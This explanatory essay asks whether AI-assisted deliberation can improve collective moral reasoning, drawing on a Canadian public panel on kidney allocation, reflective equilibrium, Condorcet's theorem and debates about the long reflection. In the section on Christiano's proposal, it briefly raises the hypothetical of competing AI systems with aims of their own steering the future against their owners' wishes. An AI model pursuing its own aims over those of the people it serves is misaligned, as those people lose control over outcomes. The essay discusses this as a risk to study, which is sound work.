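# Whether AI-assisted deliberation can improve collective moral reasoning

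## Moral deliberation and the kinds of help AI could give

AI-assisted deliberation is the use of artificial intelligence to help people reason together before they decide something. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write and answer in ordinary language. For moral questions, the idea draws on a much older hope that people who argue under fair conditions, with enough time and information, will come to see which arguments are better. If that hope is sound, people who begin with different moral views should converge on the same one. Whether AI could help depends on what counts as an improvement in moral reasoning and on which part of the work the AI does.

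### A case: who gets the kidney

*Adding epitope compatibility to deceased donor kidney allocation criteria* (Edwards, Bentley and colleagues, 2023) describes five two-hour Zoom sessions, held in November and December 2021, in which 32 members of the Canadian public advised on who should receive kidneys from dead donors. The median wait for such a kidney in Canada was close to four years, and more than 40% of the transplanted kidneys fail within ten years. Canadian practice prioritized patients by time on the waiting list, blood group and some other clinical factors. A newer method, matching by epitope compatibility, compares small segments of the tissue proteins that can provoke an immune attack, and could help transplanted kidneys last longer. But under this method a kidney may go to a well-matched newcomer ahead of someone who has waited for years, and people who lack the epitopes common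 among donors could wait exceptionally long.

The organisers posted invitations to 35,000 households and chose participants who varied in region, age, education and background. They excluded health professionals, lobbyists, and anyone who had kidney disease or was close to someone who did. Everyone received an information booklet and heard from a transplant doctor, a bioethicist, an Indigenous elder and a patient. The group then wrote nine recommendations and voted on them. Thirty of the 31 people present voted to add the new matching to the existing criteria, and one abstained. They split on whether a patient's quality of life should be a priority, with 11 for, 12 against and 7 abstaining.

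The participants argued about factual, moral and procedural questions. They spent a lot of time on the factual question of how much longer a well-matched kidney lasts, on which evidence was still coming in. The moral question was whether extra years of a working kidney for one patient outweigh the years another has already spent waiting, which no clinical trial could answer. The procedural questions included who should settle the details, how fast the change should come, and how much weight a vote should carry when four people have had to leave before it. The organisers faced that last question more than the participants did.

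In practice the three kinds of question overlap, as they did in the disagreement over whether to consider quality of life. Some supporters saw the criterion as protection for patients in remote places. Most participants objected that quality of life is subjective and hard to turn into a rule, others believed that the existing system already covered it, and others thought that long-lasting kidneys mattered more. Better information could settle whether the existing system covers quality of life and might help measure it, but would not settle whether long-lasting kidneys matter more. Participants in a German study also found organ allocation hard to decide. *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation* (Oedingen, Bartling and colleagues, 2020) describes six focus groups with 31 people in Hannover. None of the groups reached a final decision on how to allocate organs,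 though people there also wanted to combine several criteria. The format probably explains part of the difference, since the Canadians knew that they had to give policymakers a text.

### Deliberation and reflective equilibrium

Deliberation means exchanging and weighing reasons to decide what to believe or do. It differs from bargaining, in which participants from the Prairies might have offered to back a public education programme in return for an exception for rural patients, and from voting alone, which the organisers could have arranged by posting 35,000 ballots. The Canadians voted only after arguing, and they recorded their reasons. Edwards and colleagues put more weight on those reasons than on the vote counts, because people on opposite sides of a vote sometimes disagree only about a word.

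The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* treats moral reasoning as a kind of practical reasoning that aims at deciding what to do and, when it succeeds, ends in an intention. A group has no single mind to form an intention, so its nearest equivalent is a recommendation that most members will support. This is one reason it is harder to say whether a group has reasoned well than whether a person has.

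The standard account of how an individual reasons well comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls. It describes reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit each other. Suppose a participant holds the principle that each kidney should go where it will work longest, but also judges it wrong to let a patient get closer to death because the next person in line is a slightly better match. The two conflict, so she has to revise one. She can add an exception to the principle, as 23 of the participants did when they voted to let people with seriously declining health receive less well matched kidneys. Or she can keep the principle and give up the judgment, roughly as some participants did when they insisted that the best match should get the kidney.

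Rawls let only considered judgments into the process, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, neither frightened nor upset, and have nothing to gain or lose. The Canadian design comes close to this, with its booklet and its exclusion of people with a stake. The organisers said they wanted open discussion without a hierarchy of opinions, but the exclusion also meant that nobody with a vote had first-hand experience of dialysis.

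The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version of the method, which only makes the views a person starts with more coherent, from a wide one, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and anything relevant from psychology, economics or medicine. Most philosophers who use the method mean the wide version. Nobody can carry it out in its pure form, and Rawls himself doubted that anyone could. AI could help here, because much of the difficulty is the amount of material to consider.

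More material would not remove two other difficulties. Critics of the method have long complained that a set of beliefs can be coherent and still be a fiction. There may also be more than one equilibrium, even for one person. Rawls accepted that the course of the reflection could affect where it ends. This is called path dependence, meaning that the outcome varies with the order in which arguments and experiences come. A participant who hears the patient before the bioethicist might reach a different conclusion from one who hears them in the reverse order, without either making an identifiable mistake.

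### Moral facts and idealized values

Moral realists think there is a right answer about the kidneys, which the group was trying to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) describes the least demanding form of moral realism as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of these claims are true. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* calls this minimal realism and contrasts it with robust realism, which adds that the facts are objective, meaning that they hold whatever anyone thinks. Arguments about deliberation mostly require robust realism, which is what "moral realism" usually means without a qualifier. If robust realism is true, all of humanity could agree on an allocation rule after any amount of reflection and still be wrong.

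Anti-realists deny it in different ways. Noncognitivists hold that a sentence like "it is unfair to pass over the person who has waited longest" expresses an attitude rather than a claim that could be true or false. Error theorists hold that it does make such a claim, but that moral claims are never true because there are no moral facts. Non-objectivists accept moral facts but think that they depend on us. The donor's blood group doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, whereas waiting time counts towards a kidney in Canada because people made that the rule. On a non-objectivist view, unfairness is more like the rule.

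Someone who rejects robust realism can still think that people make mistakes about what to value. A common way to allow for such mistakes is to appeal to idealized values, the values a person would hold after reflecting under specified better conditions. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines a view he calls idealizing subjectivism, on which a thing is valuable relative to a person if, only if, and because that person would favour it after some process of idealization. On this view, the verdict of the person's better-informed self makes the thing valuable, whereas a realist may also consult such a self but would treat its verdict as evidence of a value that exists independently.

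Carlsmith's examples are easy to sympathise with. A man is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly pictured the lives it would save. A woman is passionate about a cause but would drop it if she knew she mainly wanted to impress a friend. In the kidney case, a participant who voted against quality of life might have voted the other way after a month of driving a neighbour to dialysis.

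It is unclear, though, whether that month would have made her wiser or only partial to her neighbour. Carlsmith's main worry is similar. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Before reading it, she would call the change brainwashing, but afterwards she would call it insight. If there is no independent truth about value, only her own two verdicts are available to settle which is right. An appeal to idealized values therefore has no definite content until someone specifies a reflection procedure, including who takes part, what information, aids and rules they have, and when it stops. The Canadian event was one such procedure, lasting about ten hours, and adding an AI would have made it a different one.

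### What gets in the way

Those ten hours were not enough. Both sessions in which the group wrote its recommendations ran 30 to 40 minutes over, and some people had to leave before two of the votes. Working memory is also limited. Nobody can keep match quality, waiting time, age, health and distance from a hospital in mind at once for a whole list of patients, and people who try tend to fall back on one or two of these factors.

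The participants' experience was also limited. Only four of the 32 lived in rural or remote places, and none had kidney disease. Motivated reasoning, the habit of looking for arguments that support a conclusion one already wants, can occur even when a person's stake is less obvious than a sick relative. A man of seventy may simply find the case for waiting time stronger than the case for thirty more years of kidney function.

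Wording influences people's views. Some of the Canadians objected to the word "fairness" in a recommendation about safeguards, and one of them preferred "equity" or "justice". Order also matters, because people tend to hold on to the first consideration raised unless a later one displaces it. And in a group of thirty, a person who sees everyone else agreeing has reasons to keep quiet that are unrelated to the question about kidneys.

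A computer can clearly help people deal with limited time and memory. It is much less clear whether it would reduce or worsen motivated reasoning and group pressure, because a system that supplies arguments on request will also supply them to someone who has already made up his mind.

### Four things "improve" can mean

The Canadian group discussed an upper limit on waiting time and decided against recommending one. In a large public survey that Edwards and colleagues cite, people had ranked waiting time above survival after the transplant. The comparison is loose, since both the people and the questions differed. Even if the sessions did change minds, we would still need to explain in what sense that could be an improvement.

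The participants' moral beliefs might have become truer. This is the meaning that depends on moral realism, though only partly. Noncognitivists and error theorists cannot use this meaning, since they hold that there are no true moral beliefs. Non-objectivists can keep a version of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a diamond's price, which depends on people but can still be known. Similarly, a participant could be right or wrong about what her own idealized values imply for the waiting list. Only the robust realist can offer a moral truth that would hold even if everybody rejected it after every kind of reflection.

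Their beliefs might instead have become more coherent, so that the principle a person states no longer contradicts the exceptions she votes for. This standard does not assume moral realism, and it is fairly easy to check. But it is a weak standard because, as Carlsmith concedes, one can imagine an ideally coherent agent that aims to maximise suffering.

Or they might have come to better understand the reasons for counting waiting time, why a patient would resent losing it, and how the argument applies to livers. A person can gain this understanding without changing her vote. She can also gain a true belief without understanding the reasons for it, through moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because a trusted source holds it. Understanding does not depend on realism either, at least if it means seeing how a consideration supports a verdict for people with certain values. A realist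 would add that some considerations are good reasons whatever anyone values.

Finally, AI could help a group reach a decision that more people can accept. This kind of help doesn't depend on moral realism, and a show of hands is enough to measure it. But vague text is easy to accept. The recommendation that there should be "safeguards/flexibility" passed with 28 votes, none against and 3 abstentions, and several participants liked it because it was unspecific. When the group tried to specify the safeguards, it became more divided, which led to the vote on quality of life. A system that drafts statements for maximum assent could therefore score very well on this measure without helping to resolve the moral question.

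### Five jobs for an AI

Most of the proposed kinds of AI help had a human counterpart in the Canadian sessions. The booklet and the transplant doctor served as informants. An AI informant could answer factual questions and lay out what others have argued for each participant separately. For example, a participant could ask how long someone with unusual epitopes would wait, or what patients who have been passed over think of the rule. This would help with limited time and participants' narrow experience. But the choice of which facts to mention first already pushes participants slightly towards a verdict. Experts, policymakers and patients reviewed the Canadian booklet repeatedly before it was finished, but nobody could review 32 private conversations in the same way as they happened.

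A Socratic assistant questions a person's moral reasoning without recommending a verdict. If someone thinks kidney allocation should make exceptions for declining health, the assistant might ask about a patient who is very sick and very likely to reject the kidney. The aim is to make the person's views more coherent and, ideally, to help them understand the issue better. A good human facilitator can do some of this, but would struggle to do it for thirty people at once.

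An artificial moral advisor goes further and recommends what to do. It can work from the user's own values, which it must represent accurately and apply consistently, or from general moral standards, which require its makers to take a side on the question the group is debating. Either way, users may defer to its moral judgment. An informant can also easily become an advisor in practice, because a participant only has to ask the chatbot how she should vote.

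An AI mediator works with the group as a whole. It drafts statements the group might endorse, as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does, or it guides the discussion. In Canada, a facilitator with more than ten years' experience led every session while note-takers put the emerging text on a shared screen. Mediation most directly concerns what people can accept, so vague statements are mainly a problem for mediators.

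The last job is that of a delegate, which reflects in people's place. The Canadians also delegated when they left the details of the transition to policymakers, and some thought that clinical experts should work out the exact priorities. An AI delegate would take over the moral reflection itself. In one such proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) includes it among the readings on the long reflection, a proposed secure period in which humanity would work out what is valuable before making irreversible decisions.

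A delegate is attractive because time, memory and group pressure would hardly limit it, but it would be difficult to tell whether it had done its job. Carlsmith imagines a descendant of his own mind with a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrors and compute something he has no concept for. It cannot explain the appeal to him, but it tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, and he does not know whether to believe it.

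## The case that better arguments win

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for open argument in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), where he opposed censorship. He argued that a suppressed opinion may be true, and that even a false one may contain some truth that the accepted opinion lacks. Even if the accepted opinion is entirely true, people who never hear it contested will hold it as a prejudice, without knowing the grounds for it and eventually without quite knowing what it means.

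Mill called it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution, and noted that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and failed each time. He thought a true opinion's only advantage is that people keep rediscovering it until it reappears at a time when it can survive. He conceded that free discussion often makes partisans worse, and thought it mainly benefits calmer bystanders. Even so, he expected people to agree on more doctrines as humanity improved. He had mixed feelings about this convergence, because people who all agree get out of practice at defending their beliefs. He wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents and gave Socrates' questioning as an example, so he would probably have seen the point of a Socratic AI assistant.

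Mill says little about what a fair contest between arguments would look like. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas tried to define one. In a 1983 essay on discourse ethics, he adopted a set of rules from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. Under these rules, anyone able to speak and act may take part, and everyone may question or introduce any claim and express their attitudes, desires and needs. No coercion, inside or outside the discussion, may stop people from using these rights. If these conditions held, people would agree because of what Habermas called the unforced force of the better argument, rather than because of a threat or someone else's rank.

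Habermas knew that real discussions fall short of these rules, but he claimed that anyone who argues seriously already presupposes them, since it makes no sense to say "we convinced ourselves by keeping the objectors out of the room". He also held that a moral norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the foreseeable consequences of general compliance with it. The Canadian kidney sessions did fairly well on equal speaking rights but badly on inclusion, because the organisers excluded kidney patients from the vote even though an allocation rule obviously affects them.

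In his later work, Habermas held that a factual statement can be false even if everyone would accept it under ideal conditions, but that a norm is right if and only if it would deserve acceptance under those conditions. On this view, ideal agreement makes a norm right, which a robust moral realist would deny. He expected such agreement only on questions of justice, and thought that people could reasonably go on disagreeing about how to live.

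### Many minds and majority votes

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, makes the more practical argument in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that large and inclusive groups tend to decide well because their members think about problems differently. One of her examples is the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a single juror doubts that a young defendant is guilty. No juror could have refuted the prosecution's case alone, but the others gradually supply knowledge he lacks. A juror from a rough neighbourhood knows how people hold a switchblade, and an elderly juror has noticed that a witness has the marks glasses leave on the nose.

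Landemore draws on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a random group of problem solvers can outperform a group made up of the best individual solvers. The best solvers tend to search in similar ways, so they get stuck in the same places. But the result assumes that all members score solutions identically, so the whole group adopts any better solution that one member finds. That is reasonable when the group is looking for the fastest route for a donated kidney, but when it is weighing match quality against waiting time, the assumption treats the moral disagreement as already settled. Landemore accepts that her own argument needs a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the procedure.

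She combines deliberation with majority voting, for which the Marquis de Condorcet gave an argument in 1785. Suppose that voters choose between two options, one of which is right, that each voter picks the right one with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

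If *p* is 0.6, three voters are all right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If *p* is 0.4, those figures fall to about 25% and 2%. So the theorem gives no reason to trust the majority where a whole society shares a prejudice, as most free Athenians did about slavery, because adding more voters of the same kind makes the wrong answer more likely.

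Voters are independent if, whichever answer is right, one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance that another voter is mistaken. Shared information breaks this condition. All the Canadians read the same booklet, and if it had overstated how long well-matched kidneys last, they would probably have made the same mistake.

Discussion is a threat for the same reason. Suppose 99 people talk before voting and end up in eleven blocs of nine, each voting with its own opinion leader. If each leader is right with probability 0.6, the 99 votes contain no more information than 11 would, and the majority is right about 75% of the time instead of the 98% expected from 99 independent votes. Discussion may also make people more likely to be right. But to make up for the lost independence in this example, it would have to raise each leader's chance from 0.6 to about 0.78, which is a large improvement to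 expect from one conversation.

### Why arguing might work

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think large improvements do happen. Their argumentative theory, published in 2011, holds that human reasoning evolved to convince others and to judge the arguments others offer. The theory explains why people thinking alone look for reasons that support what they already believe and accept weak ones, but judge reasons from someone who disagrees with them much more strictly. One-sided reasoning is less of a problem when someone else argues the other side, as in a courtroom. If Mercier and Sperber are right, motivated reasoning does most of its harm when people think alone or with others who already agree with them.

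Supporters of this view often cite the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Most people choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. When David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave a version of the task to undergraduates, 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

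Many groups must have worked out the answer together rather than followed a member who already knew it. If 9% of individuals can solve the task, a random group of five or six has only about a 40% chance of including one of them, yet 75% of the groups solved it. Moshman and Geil likewise credited joint reasoning over imitation or peer pressure. The 75% is imprecise because there were only 20 groups, but a gap this large is hard to explain away.

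It is less clear that this result carries over to moral questions. In the Wason selection task, a student who understands why the 7 must be turned over can ask the others to imagine an A on its other side, and most of them will see the point at once. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin found that one or two correct members are often enough to persuade a group when the answer can be demonstrated, while on matters of judgment the initial majority usually prevails. No such demonstration can settle whether a year on the waiting list should outweigh a year of kidney function in allocating transplants. Mill wrote that in geometry all the argument is on one side, whereas in morals and politics most of the case for an opinion consists of answering the case for its rivals.

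Some moral arguments come close to proof, because they show a person that two of their own views conflict, though not which one to give up. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and Sperber cite the British campaign against the slave trade as a case where moral argument changed public opinion, and the abolitionists often appealed to principles their audience already professed. It is a good example, but they chose it knowing that the campaign had succeeded. Deliberative polls and experiments on moral tasks provide a less selective test.

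### What persuasion has to favour

A toy model helps to show how much the optimists need. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Suppose that a moral question has a right answer and that people discuss it in rounds. In each round, a mistaken person moves to the right view with probability *a*, and a person who holds the right view moves to the mistaken one with probability *b*. If *x* is the share of people who are right, the share in the next round is

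$$x' = x + a(1-x) - bx$$

The share stops changing when the two flows are equal, so that *a*(1 − *x*) = *bx*. The long-run share is therefore *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose that in each round, people who are wrong have a 6% chance of switching to the right view (*a* = 0.06), and people who are right have a 4% chance of switching to the wrong one (*b* = 0.04). If 20% of people are right at the start, about 46% are right after ten rounds, about 55% after twenty, and 60% in the long run. A group that starts at 80% falls to the same 60%. A technology that made everyone a better advocate for whatever they happened to believe might double both probabilities. The share would then reach 56% after ten rounds, but the long-run share would still be 60%. Halving *b* to 0.02 and leaving *a* unchanged would raise the long-run share to 75%. Stronger persuasion therefore doesn't raise the long-run share unless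 it also favours correct views more.

A modest advantage is also too small to produce convergence. A 60% majority is enough to win a vote, but 40% of people are still wrong at any given time, and individuals keep changing sides. Near-unanimity requires *b* to be close to zero compared with *a*, which means that people who have found the right view must almost never lose it. That is believable for the card with the 7. It may also be true of the rejection of slavery, which few people who have grown up with it seem inclined to reconsider. Mill's point about rediscovery is a reason to think that *a* is never quite zero, but not that *b* is small, and his worry that people forget the grounds for their beliefs suggests that it might not be.

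The model leaves a lot out, including any tendency to join the larger side. If people have that tendency, the result can depend on the group's initial opinions, and a mistaken majority can persist indefinitely.

### The long reflection

Extra time brings the group in the model closer to its long-run share but does not change that share. Similarly, the long reflection, which is usually described by its length, would have to make people better at telling good moral arguments from bad ones. The philosopher William MacAskill, who popularised the idea, thought of it partly in that way.

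*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's remarks on the idea from two 2018 interviews. He notes that Aristotle defended slavery despite being brilliant and committed to ethics, so we are probably making moral mistakes as serious as his. He therefore thinks humanity should reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing and then, before settling other stars, spend a very long time working out what is valuable. He imagines perhaps 10 billion people debating this for 10,000 years. For a species that may last billions of years, he says, this is like a person taking a few minutes to think before choosing a career.

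During this time people would improve whatever seems good on almost any moral view, such as intelligence, knowledge of the world, empathy and the ability to cooperate. It is unclear whether these improvements would raise *a* more than *b*. More empathy probably helps, at least where the mistake comes from ignoring someone, but higher intelligence also makes people better at defending their mistakes.

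MacAskill hoped that people in such a position would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. If they didn't, he said, he would be more doubtful that a correct view exists. He would then accept a compromise in which, for example, part of civilization pursued art and flourishing and other parts pursued pure bliss. AI systems would do moral philosophy, offering arguments and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, but people would make the judgments themselves or hand that role over gradually. Although he is sympathetic to moral realism, he thought it would be reckless to tell a very capable AI to figure out what is right and then do it.

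The philosopher Toby Ord gave the idea its best-known form in *The Precipice* (2020), where it is the second of three stages. In the first, humanity makes itself safe from existential risks, which threaten its extinction or the permanent loss of its potential. In the third, it sets out to fulfil that potential. Ord's version is much less monastic than MacAskill's. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that it would be a public conversation, possibly lasting centuries, which people could join or ignore. In passages of the book that MichaelA quotes, he compares it to the Renaissance and says that life and progress in most areas would carry on. Humanity would only need to be confident enough about its broad aims before each step that might lock in a large part of its future. For the most drastic options, it could require a large supermajority, as constitutions do.

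In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord says the conversation should track the truth and reach a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than one that reflects who holds power at the time. He admits that current political debate falls far short of this. If ethics turns out to depend on what people happen to like, he expects disagreements that no argument can resolve, and he would settle for the best achievable compromise.

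Proposals for how long this deliberation should take range from centuries to a million years. According to the *Long Reflection Reading List*, people working on the question have recently begun to take seriously the possibility that it could last only weeks, because very fast AI systems would do most of the thinking. People would then be delegating that thinking to the AI systems, and would understand the reasons for the conclusions only if the systems explained them well.

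### Hanson, Stocker and Vinding

In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson objects that the plan rests on a misunderstanding of how irreversible change happens. In excerpts that appear in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that it mostly comes from many small, correlated choices, which within a few decades add up to something enormously difficult to undo. Preventing this kind of drift for centuries would take a far more intrusive world government than preventing nuclear war, which only requires stopping a few exceptional events. People would grow used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going indefinitely.

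One reply on the same page is that the long reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as it kept a truth-seeking core and ruled out changes that are irreversible even in principle. Hanson answered that this makes the distinction meaningless, since almost anything except extinction can be reversed with enough effort. Another reply is that the alternatives are worse. Several people cited Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes a society of emulated human brains that many readers find bleak. Hanson said he would prefer an unconstrained version of that society to an eternal long reflection, so the disagreement is partly about values.

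His objection is stronger against MacAskill's 10,000-year version than against Ord's, in which most things keep changing. But a problem with Ord's version is that the people reflecting would change too, in ways that no argument had supported.

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) argues that humanity could not begin the long reflection without first making the decisions it is meant to guide. Removing the risk of nuclear war might take a world government or a single dominant power. If people enhance their intelligence in order to reflect better, they have already answered one of the main questions. Whoever reaches the stars first might also gain so much that it would be rational to break the agreement to wait, and the more likely somebody is to break it, the less reason anyone else has to keep it. The philosophers of the period might defend whatever their society depended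 on, as Aristotle defended slavery. Stocker imagines that reaching the long reflection had involved creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs, and asks whether its philosophers would be willing to give them moral weight.

MichaelA partly answers the concern about stability by arguing that a secure civilization would already have found some way to stop reckless individuals or groups from destroying everything, and might be able to use it to protect the reflection. That is plausible, but it supports Stocker's first point, since creating such a system would be one of the largest political decisions in history. The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* suggests that it may be a mistake to think of security and reflection as separate stages, because safety and keeping options open conflict so often.

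Stocker considers letting a powerful computer finish the reflection in days, which would avoid most of the waiting and the temptation to defect. He replies that building the computer would then take over the role of the long reflection, and that humanity could still go badly wrong in the meantime. He also doubts that there is a single answer to find. Following Isaiah Berlin, he argues that some ways of life, such as those of Athens and Sparta or the classical and Christian ideals, have real merits that cannot be combined in one society. More computing power would not make them compatible. MacAskill and Ord both allow for this possibility by falling back on compromise, but compromise is a smaller gain than the one that makes thousands of years of waiting seem worthwhile.

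Magnus Vinding's 2022 objection, which the reading list includes among its criticisms, is to Ord's view that the present generation should secure the future and can leave later ones to work out what an ideal world would be. Vinding argues that people who postpone that question still need values to decide which dangers to tackle first. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, described a similar problem in 2018 for people whose first priority is preventing suffering. They are told that if humanity survives, wise descendants can decide not to create a future with a lot of suffering. But if careful and compassionate people end up in control, the worst futures are already unlikely. The danger is that such people won't be in control, and then the option of deciding later doesn't help. Gloor still thinks keeping options open has some value, partly because our descendants will know things that we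 don't.

MacAskill has become more guarded about convergence. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse in 2025, examines whether most people with power would come to understand accurately what makes the future good and also be motivated to pursue it. The second condition matters because a person can concede an argument without changing their behavior. In their summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, they judge a near-best future very unlikely by default. MacAskill told Wiblin (2026) that we know too little about the ideal future to aim at a specific one, and that locking in today's best guesses could make their errors permanent.

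### Letting AI do the competing

In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way for people to deliberate without having to stop competing, by which he means making money, running campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. He fears that people who compete will adopt whatever ideology spreads best and hand decisions to whichever AI is available first, and that by the time they think about what they want, competition will have changed what they want.

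His solution is to decouple deliberation from competition. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, each have an AI that earns money, defends them and fights for them if necessary. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob take as long as they like to think, talk and work out their disagreements. When they know what they want, they tell their AIs how to use the influence they have accumulated. A pause, as in the long reflection, is the special case in which deliberation finishes before competition begins. The AIs give people time and safety and don't need to contribute any moral arguments, but they must reliably do what their owners intend. If the systems that compete best have aims of their own, those aims will determine the future whatever Alice and Bob decide. And if events become so strange that Alice no longer knows what she would want her AI to do, her AI will have to interrupt her deliberation to ask.

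Christiano acknowledges ways that the separation between deliberation and competition can fail. Alice and Bob need to talk in order to learn from each other, but every conversation is also a chance to manipulate. They could deliberate apart for a long time and lose what they might have learned, or agree on rules against manipulation, which they would then have to define and enforce. Their relative power can also affect deliberation. While neither knows who will end up stronger, both would gladly promise to treat the other with respect. But competition moves faster than deliberation, so one may be far ahead before they have agreed on anything.

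He also worries about losing the good that competition does. Suppose Bob's community has terrible habits of reasoning. Normally it would lose ground to communities with better ones, but if its AIs protect its share of the world's resources, it can stay wrong indefinitely. Larks made a related criticism of the long reflection in 2022, arguing that restrictions on physical progress could undermine people's rationality and therefore their capacity for moral progress.

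Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about these problems for years, went further in an exchange with Christiano. He suggested that good habits of reasoning may have spread mainly because societies that had them conquered or outcompeted the others, and that nobody knows how to keep them without that pressure. Dai thought bad deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest living people could avoid and another 10% to harder ones. He saw little evidence that societies get permanently stuck in bad ideas, and Dai granted that direct evidence would be hard to find. But Dai also asked why Christiano was so sure that nearly everyone would eventually abandon such ideas, and how that would happen.

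## The objection that people disagree about which arguments are better

The case for open argument depends on better arguments winning more often than worse ones. In the toy model of persuasion, this meant that people who are wrong switch sides more readily than people who are right. But the people in the model can't check whether this happens, because they disagree about which view is right and so can't tell which switches were toward it.

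To decide by the better argument, a group needs a standard for "better", even if nobody states it. People disagree about these standards too. A member who wants to defend hers must give an argument, which the others must judge by some standard. If they use the one she is defending, her argument is circular. If they use another, somebody can ask her to defend that one as well. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus thought that such a dispute could only go on forever, go in a circle or stop at an assumption that the other side rejects.

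In the Canadian kidney sessions, for example, some participants objected that a quality-of-life criterion would be hard to turn into a rule. They were assuming that a good criterion is one that officials can apply consistently. A supporter could answer that some things matter even if they are hard to measure. More evidence about kidneys, whether from a doctor or a chatbot, would not settle that disagreement.

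### The repugnant conclusion

Population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, has a purer case of this disagreement, because its thought experiments stipulate all the facts. Total utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out a consequence of this view that he called the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people with excellent lives, each at a wellbeing of 100, have a total wellbeing of 1,000 billion. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each at a wellbeing of 1, have a total of 2,000 billion, so the theory ranks their world higher.

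Suppose that Nadia thinks this refutes total utilitarianism. She thinks a moral theory has to fit our firmest judgments about cases, much as a scientific theory has to fit observations. Tom accepts the conclusion and distrusts the judgment. He argues that nobody can picture two trillion lives and that people's feelings hardly respond to large numbers. In a study by William Desvousges and colleagues, people offered about $80 on average to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. Nadia replies that she is repelled by how little each life contains, and that she isn't misjudging how many lives there are. Tom takes her reply as further evidence of the bias.

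Parfit also gave an argument that starts from claims Nadia probably accepts. The first step takes the ten billion people at 100 and adds ten billion others, on a distant planet, at 50. Nobody loses, and the new people have lives well worth living, so the change doesn't seem to make things worse. The second step moves everyone to 80. The average rises from 75 to 80, the total rises too, and the inequality disappears, which looks like an improvement. So twenty billion people at 80 seem better off, taken together, than ten billion at 100. Taking both steps 21 times in total, in the same proportions, gives about 21 quadrillion people with a wellbeing just under 1.

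Nadia and Tom can both check this reasoning. They will agree that she must either accept the conclusion or deny that adding good lives is harmless, that the levelling is an improvement, or that "better than" carries over from one step to the next. They won't agree on which to choose. This fits *Relativism, Coherence, and the Problems of Philosophy* (Millgram 2011), which describes philosophy's established results as either negative or conditional. Conditional results are still progress, since people learn from them what their views commit them to, but Nadia and Tom disagree about which commitments are unacceptable.

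Reflective equilibrium doesn't settle their dispute, because it requires each of them to make principles and judgments fit without specifying which should give way when they conflict. Carlsmith, whose essay on idealized values raises this problem, considers borrowing the standards that work in physics or mathematics, where we can see which ways of reasoning get the right answers. But simplicity, he says, is a virtue in science because, presumably, the truth there is often simple. If there is no independent truth about value, it is unclear why a simple set of values would be preferable to a messy one. A robust realist thinks there is such a truth, but she has no list of known moral truths that she could use to check whether simplicity is a guide to it.

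### Disagreement between capable people

Nadia and Tom can disagree in this way without being stupid, biased or insincere. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), listed reasons why conscientious people who reason freely will still disagree, and called them the burdens of judgment. The evidence is often complex and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter can weigh them differently. Moral concepts are vague and leave hard cases to interpretation. How a person weighs values depends on her whole experience of life, which differs from everyone else's. Both sides often have serious considerations of different kinds in their favor. No society has room for every value, so people have to choose between values they all cherish.

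Most of these burdens were present in the kidney sessions. Rawls concluded that a free society will always contain several incompatible but reasonable moral outlooks, and that only the oppressive use of state power could keep everyone committed to one of them. On his account, we should expect persistent disagreement when people's reasoning works normally. This directly challenges the hope that better conditions for reasoning will bring convergence.

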